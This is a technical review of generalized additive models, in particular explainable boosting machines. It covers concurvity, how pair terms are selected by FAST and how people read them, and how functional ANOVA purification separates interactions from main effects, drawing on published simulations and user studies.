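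The simulation with outcomes from a spline model was part of a larger test of data fidelity. It covered six datasets, and five fitted models generated the outcomes: an EBM, an XGBoost GAM, a spline, FLAM and logistic regression. For each simulation they scored the algorithms from 0 for the curves furthest from the truth to 100 for the closest, and then took each algorithm's worst score across the five generators. Averages over the datasets were:

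| Algorithm | AUC on real outcomes | Feature density | Worst-case fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic EBM | 0.866 | 20.4 | 38.1 |
| XGBoost GAM | 0.866 | 18.8 | 52.2 |
| Spline | 0.865 | 19.3 | 35.1 |
| FLAM | 0.864 | 17.2 | 53.8 |
| Greedy EBM | 0.862 | 16.2 | 22.8 |

The AUCs differ by at most 0.004, while fidelity ranges from 23 to 54, so accuracy is a poor guide to whether a curve is right. Spreading credit across many features doesn't guarantee fidelity either, since FLAM relies on few features and had the highest score. Each algorithm tended to do best on data generated by its own kind of model, so the researchers looked at the worst case.

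Nobody knows the true curves for real outcomes, so they instead trained models on five random halves of the training data, averaged the predictions and measured the remaining error, which mostly reflects the algorithm's systematic errors. XGBoost did best on this measure. But the measure is calculated from predictions, so it can't distinguish two models that make the same predictions but divide credit differently among features.

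Chang and colleagues conclude that tree-based GAMs are the most trustworthy. They ranked five algorithms on six criteria and added the ranks, which put the cyclic EBM narrowly ahead of XGBoost, 12.5 to 13 (lower is better). One criterion is high feature density, which not every reader will consider a virtue. Without it, the totals are 11.5 for the EBM and 9 for XGBoost, so the evidence for tree-based models in general is stronger than the evidence for EBMs in particular.

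### Concurvity

Statisticians call this redundancy concurvity: curves of some features can reproduce a curve of another. Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, define perfect concurvity as the existence of functions, not all zero, that cancel out for every case in the data:

$$c_0 + g_1(x_1) + g_2(x_2) + \dots + g_p(x_p) = 0$$

Adding any multiple of this sum to a model changes none of its predictions. If the functions are straight lines, this is collinearity.

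A table of correlations between features can miss concurvity. Siems and colleagues drew numbers $Z$ from a normal distribution and used $Z$ and $|Z|$ as the two features, which are uncorrelated even though the first determines the second. They fitted a neural additive model, a GAM with a small neural network for each curve, to an outcome equal to $|Z|$. The two features' contributions had a correlation of 0.92.

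Flexible curves make the problem worse. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) points out that in a finite sample, a sufficiently flexible function can produce concurvity by passing through the data points. An EBM with a separate bin for almost every patient has some of this flexibility, although early stopping limits how much of it the fit uses.

Siems and colleagues propose adding a penalty during training, the average absolute correlation between the contributions of each pair of features:

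$$R = \frac{2}{p(p-1)} \sum_{i<j} |\text{Corr}(f_i(x_i), f_j(x_j))|$$

In a test with two identical features, the unpenalised model used both. The penalised model used only one, and which one depended on the random starting point. When the correlation between the features was 0.9 instead of 1, the penalised model was more likely to use the feature that determined the outcome. Moderate penalties removed the concurvity without increasing the error.

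The penalty helps most clearly in the paper's time-series example, which has a daily and a weekly cycle. A flexible model fitted the data well, but its two curves contained rapid waves that cancelled each other out. The penalty removed the waves with little loss of accuracy. When features are identical, however, the penalty only makes the model assign their effect to an arbitrary one of them instead of sharing it.

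Zhang and colleagues make the same objection using simulated data in which three features directly affect the outcome. A model using those three features had an RMSE of 0.528. Replacing one with a feature that had helped generate it raised the RMSE to 0.539, but repeated runs varied by about 0.01, so an analyst who saw only the errors would have little reason to prefer the right model. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend showing domain experts several good models instead of one.

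They also show that contributions can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other nonlinearly. In their example, the outcome depends on the smaller of two features. No sum of single-feature curves could represent this interaction correctly, so the example is weaker evidence against the penalty than it seems.

Refitting a model with a different algorithm is a practical way to check its curves. *The Quadrilateral Loss* (2026) argues that if two procedures produce different curves where data are plentiful, at least one has not finished fitting. When features are strongly correlated, however, both may have finished and found equally good fits. The paper suggests combining the concurvity penalty with its own penalty on interactions, but does not test the combination.

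The penalty of Siems and colleagues requires a model whose curves can be trained by gradient descent, so it doesn't apply directly to an EBM's trees. An analyst can still calculate R for a fitted EBM using InterpretML's eval_terms function, which returns every term's contribution for every case. A low R doesn't prove that the features are distinct, because if greedy fitting has given all the credit to one of two identical features, the other's curve is flat and their contributions show no correlation.

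When one feature is an exact copy of another, the model can divide their effect between them in any way without changing the sum of their contributions, so their importance as a group stays the same. In the copied-feature experiment of Bosschieter and colleagues, the pair was about twice as important as either feature, so a ranking of single features would have understated the shared effect by half. A pair can also be less important than either feature alone, as happened when two correlated features had opposite effects.

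### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

Even if every algorithm drew the same curve, that curve might not show the effect of changing the feature. A well-known example is in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), which describes a US project in the mid-1990s that used machine learning to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression.

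Another program in the project produced readable rules, including one that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with a history of asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used this rule to decide whom to admit would have sent home people who needed that treatment.

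The project's researchers knew how to correct the neural networks for asthma, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what other similar patterns the networks had learned. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could see the weight for asthma and change it.

Caruana and colleagues later fitted a GAM with ten pair terms to 14,199 of the project's patients. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression, and its asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. They suggest that an expert can either delete the term or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. The plots also showed lower predicted risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, a pattern the original project's researchers had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive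 care, and recommended investigating before changing the terms.

Doctors can see the asthma term, so they can recognise the problem and supply knowledge that is missing from the data. They must judge how high to redraw the asthma effect, because the data don't show what would have happened to these patients without intensive care. Deleting the term may not be enough, since the model also has features for wheezing and chronic lung disease, which could carry part of the same pattern.

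Leaving out a relevant variable, in this case the care each patient received, biases a curve. Adding the variable can still leave the curve undetermined if it is too closely related to a feature already in the model. If nearly all patients with asthma went to intensive care and few others did, the two features would be nearly identical, and the model would have little basis for separating their effects. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* proves more generally that a feature's direct effect is not identifiable under concurvity.

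Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing features would change the curves of the others. *NODE-GAM* (2021), which introduces another neural GAM, likewise advises readers to treat its curves as associations until a causal study confirms them.

### How data scientists read the plots

*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) tested whether data scientists notice such problems. The study used two tools, InterpretML and SHAP. Several of the researchers had helped develop InterpretML. SHAP is a post-hoc method that divides each prediction among the features using a formula from game theory.

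The researchers first watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company explore a model of the Adult income data. Six used a GAM and five used SHAP, and all had a tutorial. The researchers had deliberately added flaws to the data. For example, they had replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average, which produced a spike in the age plot. Only four participants noticed a problem. One GAM user saw the spike and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

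The data also listed education twice, as a category and as a number, so the model could split education's effect between two plots and make each look less important. Three of the 11 participants noticed the duplication. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six issues in the study, yet they rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, only 1.9% across both tools could accurately explain the score axis of a single-feature plot, and another 7.5% were partly right. Nearly half misunderstood it, often mistaking the score for the model's prediction or the outcome. About two-thirds nevertheless rated the model favourably for deployment.

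For about half of the respondents, the researchers had shuffled the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. These respondents were less confident that the model was reasonable, but no less willing to deploy it. People with more machine-learning experience, and those who read the plots more accurately, gave lower deployment ratings.

GAM users answered more questions correctly than SHAP users and reported less mental effort. *NODE-GAM* cites this result as evidence that people can interpret GAMs. The comparison is imperfect because the SHAP group saw explanations of a different model, and GAM users could still have misread the axis while doing better than SHAP users. In a later paper, Kaur et al. (2024) cite several studies in which practitioners and lay users misused or over-trusted interpretability tools.

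## Adding pairs of features: how pair terms are chosen and read

Most EBMs contain pair terms as well as curves, because a sum of curves can't represent an effect of age that depends on blood pressure. Lou, Caruana and colleagues, in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* (2013), blamed this limitation for the gap in accuracy between GAMs and full-complexity models, which may combine any number of features at once. They proposed adding a function of two features for each pair in a selected set $S$:

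$$g(E[y]) = b_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{(i,j)\in S} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

"Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions" introduced the name GA2M for a generalized additive model with pair terms. An EBM with pair terms is a GA2M. A pair needs a term only if the joint effect of the two features differs from the sum of their separate effects. The paper gives the example $\log(x_1^2x_3) + x_2x_3$. The logarithm equals $2\log x_1 + \log x_3$, so two curves can represent it, and only the product of $x_2$ and $x_3$ requires a pair term.

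An EBM stores each pair term as a table with one cell for every combination of bins. The software draws the table as a heatmap, where each cell's colour shows how much that cell adds to the score. InterpretML allows up to 64 bins per feature in pair terms by default, so one heatmap can have 4,096 cells.

### Reading a curve together with its heatmaps

The invented patient from the first section had a score of −0.8 and a probability of 0.31. Suppose the model also has a pair term for age and blood pressure, and this patient's cell contains +0.5. The score rises to −0.3 and the probability to 1/(1 + e^0.3), or 0.43. The 0.5 belongs to age and blood pressure jointly, and the model does not divide it between them. A post-hoc method such as SHAP can split it, but the split depends on that method's rule.

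Questions about changing a feature also get harder. If a patient's age goes from 50 to 70, the score changes by

$$f_a(70) - f_a(50) + \sum_k \left[f_{ak}(70, x_k) - f_{ak}(50, x_k)\right]$$

where $f_a$ is the age curve and the sum covers every feature $k$ that shares a pair term with age. Each bracket compares two cells in one heatmap, in the slice that matches the patient's value of feature $k$. The sum can therefore differ from patient to patient.

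*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) measures how much a feature's effect can differ. In a GA2M of hourly bicycle rentals, the hour of the day had one curve and appeared in seven heatmaps. For each of the 17,379 hours in the data, the researchers calculated how the prediction would change between 8 am and 10 am. The middle 90% of the changes ranged from −430 to −257 rentals on working days and from +54 to +215 on days off. The prediction fell every hour from 6 pm to 11 pm on 97% of working days and 78% of days off.

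A heatmap is easy to simplify when one of its features has only two values. For example, the heatmap for hour and type of day (working day or day off) has only two rows. Adding each row to the hour's curve gives one curve for each type of day, and no information is lost. The rental model would still have six other heatmaps involving the hour.

### How FAST scores a pair

There are 190 possible pairs of 20 features and 4,950 pairs of 100. Fitting a complete term for each would take too long, so Lou and colleagues devised a quick method, FAST, to rank them:

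1. Fit the main effects and calculate the residuals.
2. Divide each feature into b bins with roughly equal numbers of cases.
3. For a given pair, place one cut on each feature. The two cuts divide the cases into four quadrants.
4. Predict the mean residual in each quadrant, and calculate how much this reduces the squared error.
5. Try every combination of cuts. The largest reduction is the strength of the pair.
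6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for every pair and sort the pairs by strength.

If the residuals in quadrant r sum to $S_r$ and the quadrant has $n_r$ cases, the reduction in step 4 is

$$\sum_{r=1}^{4} \frac{S_r^2}{n_r}$$

This is the formula for a tree with two leaves, extended to four groups.

In the four-cell example, the main effects left residuals of +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5. Each feature has only one possible cut, so each quadrant contains one cell. The quadrant means therefore equal the residuals, and this pair of cuts removes all the remaining error. Two straight cuts rarely fit a real interaction this well, but FAST only has to rank the pairs correctly, because a later stage fits the terms.

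With 32 bins there are 31 × 31 = 961 combinations of cuts for each pair, and a careless program would go through the whole dataset for each one. FAST goes through it once per pair, recording the sum of the residuals and the number of cases in every cell of the b-by-b grid. It then works with running totals, called cumulative histograms. Let a be the sum of the residuals below both cuts, R the sum below the first feature's cut, C the sum below the second feature's cut, and T the overall sum. The four quadrants are:

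| | Second feature below its cut | Second feature above its cut |
|---|---|---|
| First feature below its cut | a | R − a |
| First feature above its cut | C − a | T − R − C + a |

The program has to calculate only a, and the rest follows by subtraction. When the first feature's cut moves up by one bin, a grows by the cells in that bin that lie below the other cut. Each combination of cuts therefore takes a small, fixed amount of computation, and the computing time per pair is O(b² + N), proportional to the number of grid cells plus the number of cases, N.

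Lou and colleagues first considered adding the best pair, refitting the entire model and searching for the next pair. This was too slow for large datasets, so they settled on two stages. The first fits the main effects, and the second leaves them fixed and boosts the top-ranked pairs on the residuals.

Ordinary tree fitting would work poorly in the second stage because it chooses the first cut without considering later ones. Once the main effects have converged, no single cut reduces the error, so the first cut would be random. In the four-cell example, a cut on A leaves an average residual of zero on both sides. Lou and colleagues' program instead searches for three cuts together, one on the first feature and a separate one on the second feature for each side of that cut. It also tries the two features with their roles swapped and keeps the better result.

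InterpretML provides the ranking through a separate function, *measure_interactions*, which returns a list of pairs with their strengths and uses 32 bins by default. An analyst can inspect the list before deciding which pairs to include.

### How far to trust the ranking

The best evidence on the ranking comes from artificial data, where researchers know which features interact. Lou and colleagues generated 10,000 points from a function of ten features in which 11 pairs interact. FAST ranked ten of these pairs at the top but put the eleventh below a false pair. Two older methods ranked all 11 above every false pair, but they were 1,000 to 10,000 times slower. FAST took about ten seconds, mostly to fit the additive model. Grove, an older method that compares the errors of models allowed to use a given interaction with those of models that are not, took almost a week.

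A second test used randomly generated functions and between 100 and a million rows. The researchers measured average precision, which is 1 if every true pair ranks above every false one. With ten features and a million rows, FAST usually achieved a perfect ranking. With 100 features, it needed about a million rows to exceed 0.7. The 100-feature functions had 1,000 interactions each, so pairs may be easier to rank in data with a few strong interactions. Even so, a heatmap in a model of 100 features and a few thousand patients is weak evidence that its two features interact.

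FAST ranked pairs best with about eight bins. With fewer bins, it can miss some kinds of interaction, and with more, it is more likely to pick up noise as a weak one. The differences were small, so InterpretML's default of 32 is unlikely to hurt the rankings much.

Correlated features can also make FAST select false pairs. If $x_1$ interacts with $x_2$, and $x_3$ is nearly a copy of $x_2$, then $x_1$ and $x_3$ also appear to interact. FAST examines each pair in isolation, so it can't distinguish the false pair from the true one. Lou and colleagues argued that the second stage corrects this mistake, because there the false pair competes with the true one. They tested this on the function with 11 true pairs by making $x_6$, which had no effect on the outcome, correlate with $x_1$ at 0.5 or 0.95. FAST wrongly selected the pair of $x_2$ and $x_6$. As boosting proceeded on the top 20 pairs, the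 false pair's weight, measured by the standard deviation of its contributions, quickly shrank.

The reply works only if the true pair is also on the list, and it isn't always. In *Using Model-Based Trees with Boosting to Fit Low-Order Functional ANOVA Models*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2022) simulated an outcome with eight true pairs and let the EBM choose ten. It found all eight when the features were uncorrelated. At a correlation of 0.5, it missed two, with both 50,000 and 500,000 rows, because pairs that imitated the stronger true pairs took their places.

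Because FAST uses simple quadrants, it can also miss a strong interaction with a complicated shape. Another simulated outcome included $\sin(\pi x_5)\sin(\pi x_6)$, which alternates between positive and negative patches like a chessboard. Each quadrant contains patches of both signs, which largely cancel out in the quadrant's mean. At a correlation of 0.5, the EBM missed this pair and another involving a sine wave.

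### Main effects first, pairs second

Hu and colleagues also object to fitting the model in two stages. They compare this to a regression with two correlated predictors, where fitting the first alone and then the second to the residuals gives the first too much credit, a problem that fitting both together avoids.

In an invented example, A and B are each −1 or +1 equally often, and the outcome is A times B. A third feature, C, has no effect of its own but equals A times B in 90% of cases. The model has one pair term, for A and B:

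| | C's main effect | Pair term for A and B | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two stages | ±0.80 | ±0.36 | 0.23 |
| Fitted together | 0 | ±1.00 | 0 |

The first stage has no pair term, so it uses C as a substitute for one. The second stage can't change C's curve, so the finished model shows its largest effect for C, even though C has no effect on the outcome. A pair term containing C could correct this, because a function of two features can also include a correction to the curve of either one.

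In one simulation by Hu and colleagues, the EBM similarly gave a U-shaped effect to $x_{18}$, which was correlated with the relevant features but did not affect the outcome. The product of two positively correlated features tends to be large when both are very high or very low, so it resembles a U-shaped effect of a single feature.

The paper's own algorithm, GAMI-Tree, alternates between fitting main effects and fitting pairs for several rounds. In the second round, it learned a curve for $x_{18}$ opposite to the one from the first, and the two cancelled out. The table shows mean squared errors on test data from simulations with 500,000 rows. Noise accounts for 0.25 of each error.

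| Interactions in the outcome | Correlation | EBM | GAMI-Tree, first round only | GAMI-Tree, all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 products | 0 | 0.263 | 0.261 | 0.260 |
| 45 products | 0.5 | 0.694 | 0.563 | 0.269 |
| Eight pairs of various shapes | 0 | 0.260 | 0.258 | 0.257 |
| Eight pairs of various shapes | 0.5 | 0.354 | 0.335 | 0.259 |
| Four pairs, two with sine waves | 0 | 0.262 | 0.259 | 0.259 |
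| Four pairs, two with sine waves | 0.5 | 0.457 | 0.280 | 0.270 |

The two GAMI-Tree columns give the fairest test of the additional rounds, because the algorithm is otherwise the same. The additional rounds make almost no difference without correlation, but with it they remove most of the avoidable error in the first two simulations. In the third, the first round alone does nearly as well, so the EBM's high error there probably comes from the sine pairs that FAST missed.

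The effect may be smaller in practice. For yes-or-no outcomes, Hu and colleagues found that all the models had very similar AUCs and that repeated rounds helped only slightly. On real bicycle-rental data, the EBM's error was 0.107, compared with 0.103 for the full GAMI-Tree. In most simulations, they gave the EBM only 10 pairs for 30 features, whereas the current default would be 150. With that many pair terms, most features appear in at least one, and the second stage can correct more of the first stage's mistakes. But those corrections appear in the heatmaps, so the main-effect curves remain misleading unless the software moves the corrections back into them.

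### How many heatmaps a reader faces

By default, InterpretML adds three pairs per feature for classification and five for regression, so a model with 20 features has 60 heatmaps for classification or 100 for regression. Each pair involves two features, so each feature appears in an average of six heatmaps for classification and ten for regression. To describe the full effect of a feature such as age, a reader would have to combine its curve with every heatmap that includes it.

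The regression default of five pairs per feature includes more than half of all possible pairs when there are 20 features. With 11 or fewer features, it includes every pair, so FAST's ranking doesn't exclude any.

InterpretML advises choosing the number of pair terms mainly for interpretability. For accuracy alone, it finds 3.5 pairs per feature a good average for classification and 25 to 50 for regression, but it considers 25 to 50 too many to interpret. Some analysts may not need any pair terms. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) reports models of loan data with zero to nine pair terms. The largest improvement was 0.4% in F1, a score that is high when a model finds most of the positive cases and raises few false alarms. The paper also warns that pair terms can lead to counterintuitive conclusions.

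### Dropping terms after fitting

InterpretML suggests starting with more pairs than the analyst wants to keep and then dropping the less important ones. Deleting a term leaves the other tables unchanged, so they don't take over any of its effect unless the analyst refits the model.

For *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions* (2020), Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues needed a GA2M that doctors could review in a reasonable time. The model predicted deaths in intensive care from 34 features, which form 561 pairs. Keeping only 34 high-ranking pairs lowered the AUC from 0.852 to 0.850, well within the margin of error. They had already reduced the number of features from 714 to 34, which lowered the AUC more, from 0.872 to 0.851.

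A term can also be dropped because an expert can't justify it, whatever its importance. Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues (2026) did this in *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control*, which studied a Belgian offshore wind farm that pays or earns money when its output differs from its schedule. A neural network had learned by trial and error when to raise or lower the output, but its decisions were too opaque for use on a real wind farm, so the researchers trained an EBM to imitate it. The full EBM had five curves and all ten possible heatmaps, and the expert version had one curve and six heatmaps.

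One of the curves they removed concerned the farm's accumulated position, meaning how far it had been above or below schedule in the current 15-minute period. According to the curve, a farm above schedule should raise its output further, and one below schedule should lower it further. This makes sense when the farm is deliberately holding back power, because it continues the current strategy. But wind forecasts are often wrong, so a farm can also drift off schedule by accident, and following the curve would then increase the error, whatever the grid needed. The researchers replaced the curve with a pair term for accumulated position and forecast error, shown as a heatmap. This was easier to defend than the curve because the model would respond to the position only when the farm was holding back power.

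The simpler model imitated the network slightly less well, with an R² of 0.57 instead of 0.61. In a simulation based on real data, the average cost per megawatt of capacity per 15-minute period rose from €0.36 with the network to €0.63 with the simpler model, compared with €3.22 with no control. Giving more weight in training to the most profitable actions reduced the simpler model's cost to €0.58. The relative increase in cost was much larger than the relative loss in R², so an analyst who prunes a model should check the quantity that matters to its users.

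### Terms for three or more features

A heatmap uses its two axes for two features and colour for the score, which leaves no room for a third feature. An analyst could draw a separate heatmap for each bin of the third feature, but with 32 bins a single term would need 32 heatmaps. InterpretML can fit three-feature terms, but it leaves them out of its global explanations, which show how the model works overall. Explanations of individual predictions remain exact, because each term adds one number to a prediction, however many features it involves.

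InterpretML's *Custom Interactions* shows this on the Adult income data. Cross-entropy loss was 0.2723 with main effects only, 0.2718 with ten pairs added, and 0.2715 with ten three-feature terms added as well. An EBM with ten automatically selected pairs reached 0.2717. The three-feature terms improved the predictions very little, and the plots would not have shown them.

In other data, leaving out interactions among three or more features can matter a great deal. *Gradient Boosting with Kolmogorov-Arnold Units for Interpretable Regression beyond Pairwise Interactions* (2026) presents MJBoost, a boosting method that isn't limited to pairs of features, and tests it on artificial outcomes. The errors below are relative to the outcome's spread, so a model that always predicts the average scores about 1. The second column gives the share of the outcome's variance that comes from these interactions.

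| Outcome | Share from three or more features | EBM | MJBoost limited to pairs | MJBoost without the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, two features interact | 0% | 0.048 | 0.017 | 0.018 |
| Exponential, three features interact | 3% | 0.206 | 0.185 | 0.017 |
| Sine, two features interact | 0% | 0.097 | 0.080 | 0.091 |
| Sine, three features interact | 88% | 0.977 | 0.948 | 0.085 |

MJBoost fails in the same way as the EBM when it can use only pairs, so the failure comes from that limit and not from the fitting method. In the last row, the EBM does hardly better than predicting the average. The plots of such a model would describe it exactly, but it would have learned almost nothing, and a reader could discover this only from its accuracy.

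Line plots can show some three-feature interactions. *Interpretability-by-Design* proposes CALM, a model that gives a feature several curves and states when each one applies. In the rental model, CALM's default settings allow up to four curves for the hour of the day, including one for working days in the second year. In an artificial example, the effect of one feature followed one of four curves, depending on whether two other features were positive or negative. CALM achieved an R² of 0.990 on this example, compared with 0.711 for a GA2M.

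CALM suits effects that switch at a threshold. When an interaction changes gradually, CALM has to approximate it in steps, and on 8 of 14 real regression datasets it was less accurate than an EBM with pairs. Its plots also need careful reading, because a feature's curve doesn't always show the full effect of changing that feature. In a simple version of the rental model, the effect of temperature follows one curve until 6 am and another from 7 am, so moving the hour past that point also changes the contribution of temperature. Dotted lines mark such places, and at this one the prediction rises by 36 to 334 rentals more than the hour's curve shows.

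### How well people read pair terms

Few studies have tested whether people can read heatmaps of this kind. Kruschel and colleagues' formula for mental effort applies only to line plots.

Hegselmann and colleagues tested 12 doctors at a German university hospital. After watching a ten-minute video, each doctor examined four curves and four heatmaps from the model of deaths in intensive care. Half of the plots agreed with medical knowledge and half contradicted it. The doctors read values from each plot, judged whether three to five statements about it were true, and decided whether the final model should include it.

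The doctors read 91% of the values correctly and judged 83% of the statements correctly (guessing would give 50%). There was no large difference between curves and heatmaps. The typical doctor felt "certain" of understanding a plot. But the doctors agreed no better than chance on which plots to keep: Krippendorff's alpha was 0.01, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers think the doctors set different standards. Some included most plots and would have treated the predictions with caution, while others accepted only what matched their medical knowledge. A model pruned by experts, like the one for the wind farm, may therefore depend heavily on which experts prune it.

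One of the most frequent complaints, made in seven comments, was that the heatmaps showed only a weak signal without sharp borders. The researchers had drawn curves and heatmaps on the same colour and risk scale, so most heatmaps looked pale. They suggest trying separate scales. These would make the patterns easier to see but could also make a negligible term look as important as a strong one.

The test was easier than reading a whole model. A team had picked the eight plots from 68, partly for their medical relevance, and had avoided asking about bins too small to see. More importantly, the doctors considered each plot on its own. None of the questions required them to find a feature's effect by adding its curve to the matching slices of several heatmaps.

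A later study set that harder task. In *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects*, 25 people, from novices to experts in machine learning, answered multiple-choice questions about the hour's effect on bicycle rentals. They used CALM's curves for one set of questions, and a GA2M's curve and heatmaps for the other:

| | CALM's curves | GA2M's curve and heatmaps |
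|---|---|---|
| All answers | 54% | 34% |
| How long until the prediction falls by 50 rentals? | 40% | 12% |
| The other question | 68% | 56% |
| Answers of the 13 advanced or expert participants | 65% | 31% |

Only 3 of the 25 participants could use the heatmaps to work out when the prediction would have fallen by 50 rentals. The advanced participants did no better with the heatmaps than the group as a whole.

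The comparison between the two models is less reliable than the low scores. The researchers had developed CALM, and everyone answered the CALM questions first, with five practice questions on a simpler model as a warm-up. The heatmap questions had no warm-up, and participants may have been tired when they reached them, although they had already had some practice with the rental data. With only two questions per model, different questions could have changed the gap considerably.

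## Why pair terms must be separated from main effects

A model's curves and heatmaps add up to its exact score, but other curves and heatmaps could add up to the same score. In the four-cell example, features A and B can each be 0 or 1, and the outcomes are 0, 2, 2 and 6. One correct description is that A adds 2, B adds 2, and the two together add 2 more. Another is that the average outcome is 2.5, A and B each raise it by 1.5 when they are 1 and lower it by 1.5 when they are 0, and the pair raises it by 0.5 if A and B are equal and lowers it by 0.5 if they differ.

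Both descriptions give the same four outcomes, so no data could show which is right. But going from 0 to 1 on A's curve adds 2 in the first description and 3 in the second. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2020) argue in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* that analysts need a rule to settle this ambiguity before they interpret a GA2M.

### Contradictory descriptions of one model

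A function of two features can contain a function of just one of them, so the same model can be split into main effects and pair terms in more than one way. If an analyst adds 5 to every cell of the pair's heatmap where A is 1 and subtracts 5 from A's curve at 1, the predictions stay the same. A's curve could even slope downwards while the predictions rise with A, because the heatmap can offset the curve.

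The pair term in the four-cell example can be AND (both features are 1), OR (at least one is 1) or XOR (exactly one is 1). The intercept is 0 in every row.

| Pattern | A = 1 adds | B = 1 adds | Pair term |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 2 | 2 | +2 if both are 1 |
| OR | 4 | 4 | −2 if at least one is 1 |
| XOR | 3 | 3 | −1 if exactly one is 1 |

The two features seem to reinforce each other in the AND version of the model, but in the OR version of the same model they seem to overlap, because the pair term subtracts 2 from the curves' total of 8. Lengerich and colleagues draw four sets of tables that differ in this way and give identical predictions. They also show that the AND and OR functions have the same main effects, and that the interaction in both is the XOR pattern, with opposite signs.

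Centring fixes the height of a single curve, but it is not enough to separate pair terms from main effects. After centring, every term in both versions averages zero, yet A's effect is ±1 in the AND version and ±2 in the OR version.

The same problem affects formulas with continuous features. For example,

$$x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2 = (x_1 + 1)(x_2 + 1) - 1$$

The left side has two main effects and a product, while the right side has only a product and a constant. Lengerich and colleagues point out that an ordinary regression on $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_1x_2$ has unique coefficients, but only because both features are measured from zero. Measuring temperature in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius would change the apparent main effect of the feature it interacts with.

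### The functional ANOVA condition

The proposed rule comes from the functional ANOVA, which splits a function into main effects, pair terms and higher-order terms (ANOVA stands for analysis of variance). It requires every slice of a pair term to average zero:

$$\sum_b w(a,b)\,f_{AB}(a,b) = 0 \ \text{ for every } a, \qquad \sum_a w(a,b)\,f_{AB}(a,b) = 0 \ \text{ for every } b$$

Here $w(a,b)$ is the weight of a cell, usually the share of cases in it. In a heatmap, the weighted average of each row and each column must be zero. Main effects must also average to zero, as with ordinary centring.

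A pair term that meets this condition is uncorrelated with every function of A alone or B alone. It contains only the variation that no smaller set of features can account for, which Lengerich and colleagues call a pure interaction. With equal weights, the four-cell example has a pure interaction of ±0.5, with a variance of 0.25. The pair terms in the centred AND and OR versions have a variance of 0.75 because each also contains part of the main effects. Of all the ways to write the same function, the functional ANOVA leaves the least variance in the interactions.

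The decomposition is unique if the features' distribution is not degenerate. A distribution is degenerate when, for example, one feature is an exact copy of another.

The rule is a convention, and others can be useful too. In the AND version, 2 is A's effect when B is 0. A doctor may prefer this if B is a rare complication and 0 means the patient doesn't have it. This approach, called dummy coding, works well when every feature has a natural baseline. Blood pressure and age have none, and an EBM's fitting procedure doesn't choose one, so a reader of an unpurified plot can't know which comparison the curve shows.

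Whether two features interact also depends on the scale of the outcome. The product $x_1x_2$ contains an interaction, but its logarithm doesn't. Lengerich and colleagues generated outcomes from mixtures of the two functions. Their method found no interaction in the logarithm alone, and the interaction it found in the mixtures grew with the product's share. In an EBM for a yes-or-no outcome, the heatmaps show interactions in the log-odds, so two features that each double the odds need no pair term.

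### Moving the averages out of the heatmap

Lengerich and colleagues purify a model with an algorithm they call mass-moving. It subtracts the weighted average of each slice of a pair term from that slice and adds it to the matching point on the main-effect curve. Every prediction stays the same because the amount added equals the amount subtracted.

The table shows the algorithm applied to the AND version with equal weights. The first four columns of numbers are the cells of the pair term, labelled by the values of A and B.

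| | (0,0) | (0,1) | (1,0) | (1,1) | A's curve at 0 and 1 | B's curve at 0 and 1 | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0 |
| After averaging for each value of A | 0 | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0, 3 | 0, 2 | 0 |
| After averaging for each value of B | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0, 3 | −0.5, 2.5 | 0 |
| After centring the curves | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −1.5, +1.5 | −1.5, +1.5 | 2.5 |

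At the start, the cells where A is 1 contain 0 and 2, which average 1. The algorithm moves this 1 to A's curve, which then rises by 3 from A = 0 to A = 1. Next, it moves the averages for the two values of B, −0.5 and +0.5, to B's curve. The averages for A are still zero, so only the averages of the two curves are left to move, and these go to the intercept. Starting from the OR or XOR version gives the same final row.

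If a model has terms that each combine three features, the algorithm purifies these first and moves their averages into the pair terms. It then purifies the pair terms and moves their averages into the single-feature curves.

With equal weights, one pass over the rows and columns is enough. With unequal weights, correcting the columns can undo part of the row correction, so the algorithm has to repeat both. If 70% of cases are in cell (1,1) and 10% are in each other cell, A's effect is 3.75 after the first correction, then 3.34, 3.28 and finally 3.27.

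When features are strongly correlated, the algorithm can converge more slowly than Lengerich and colleagues claim to prove. Their proof says that the mass still to be moved at least halves with each pass. But if 49% of cases are in (0,0), 49% in (1,1) and 1% in each other cell, every pass after the first removes only 8% of the remaining error. A's effect is 3.96 after the first correction and takes 57 passes to come within 0.01 of its final value, 3.00. In the paper's tests, nearly all the mass moved in the first pass, but these used equal or random weights, which don't imitate strong correlation. The algorithm still reaches the right answer if the program doesn't stop too early.

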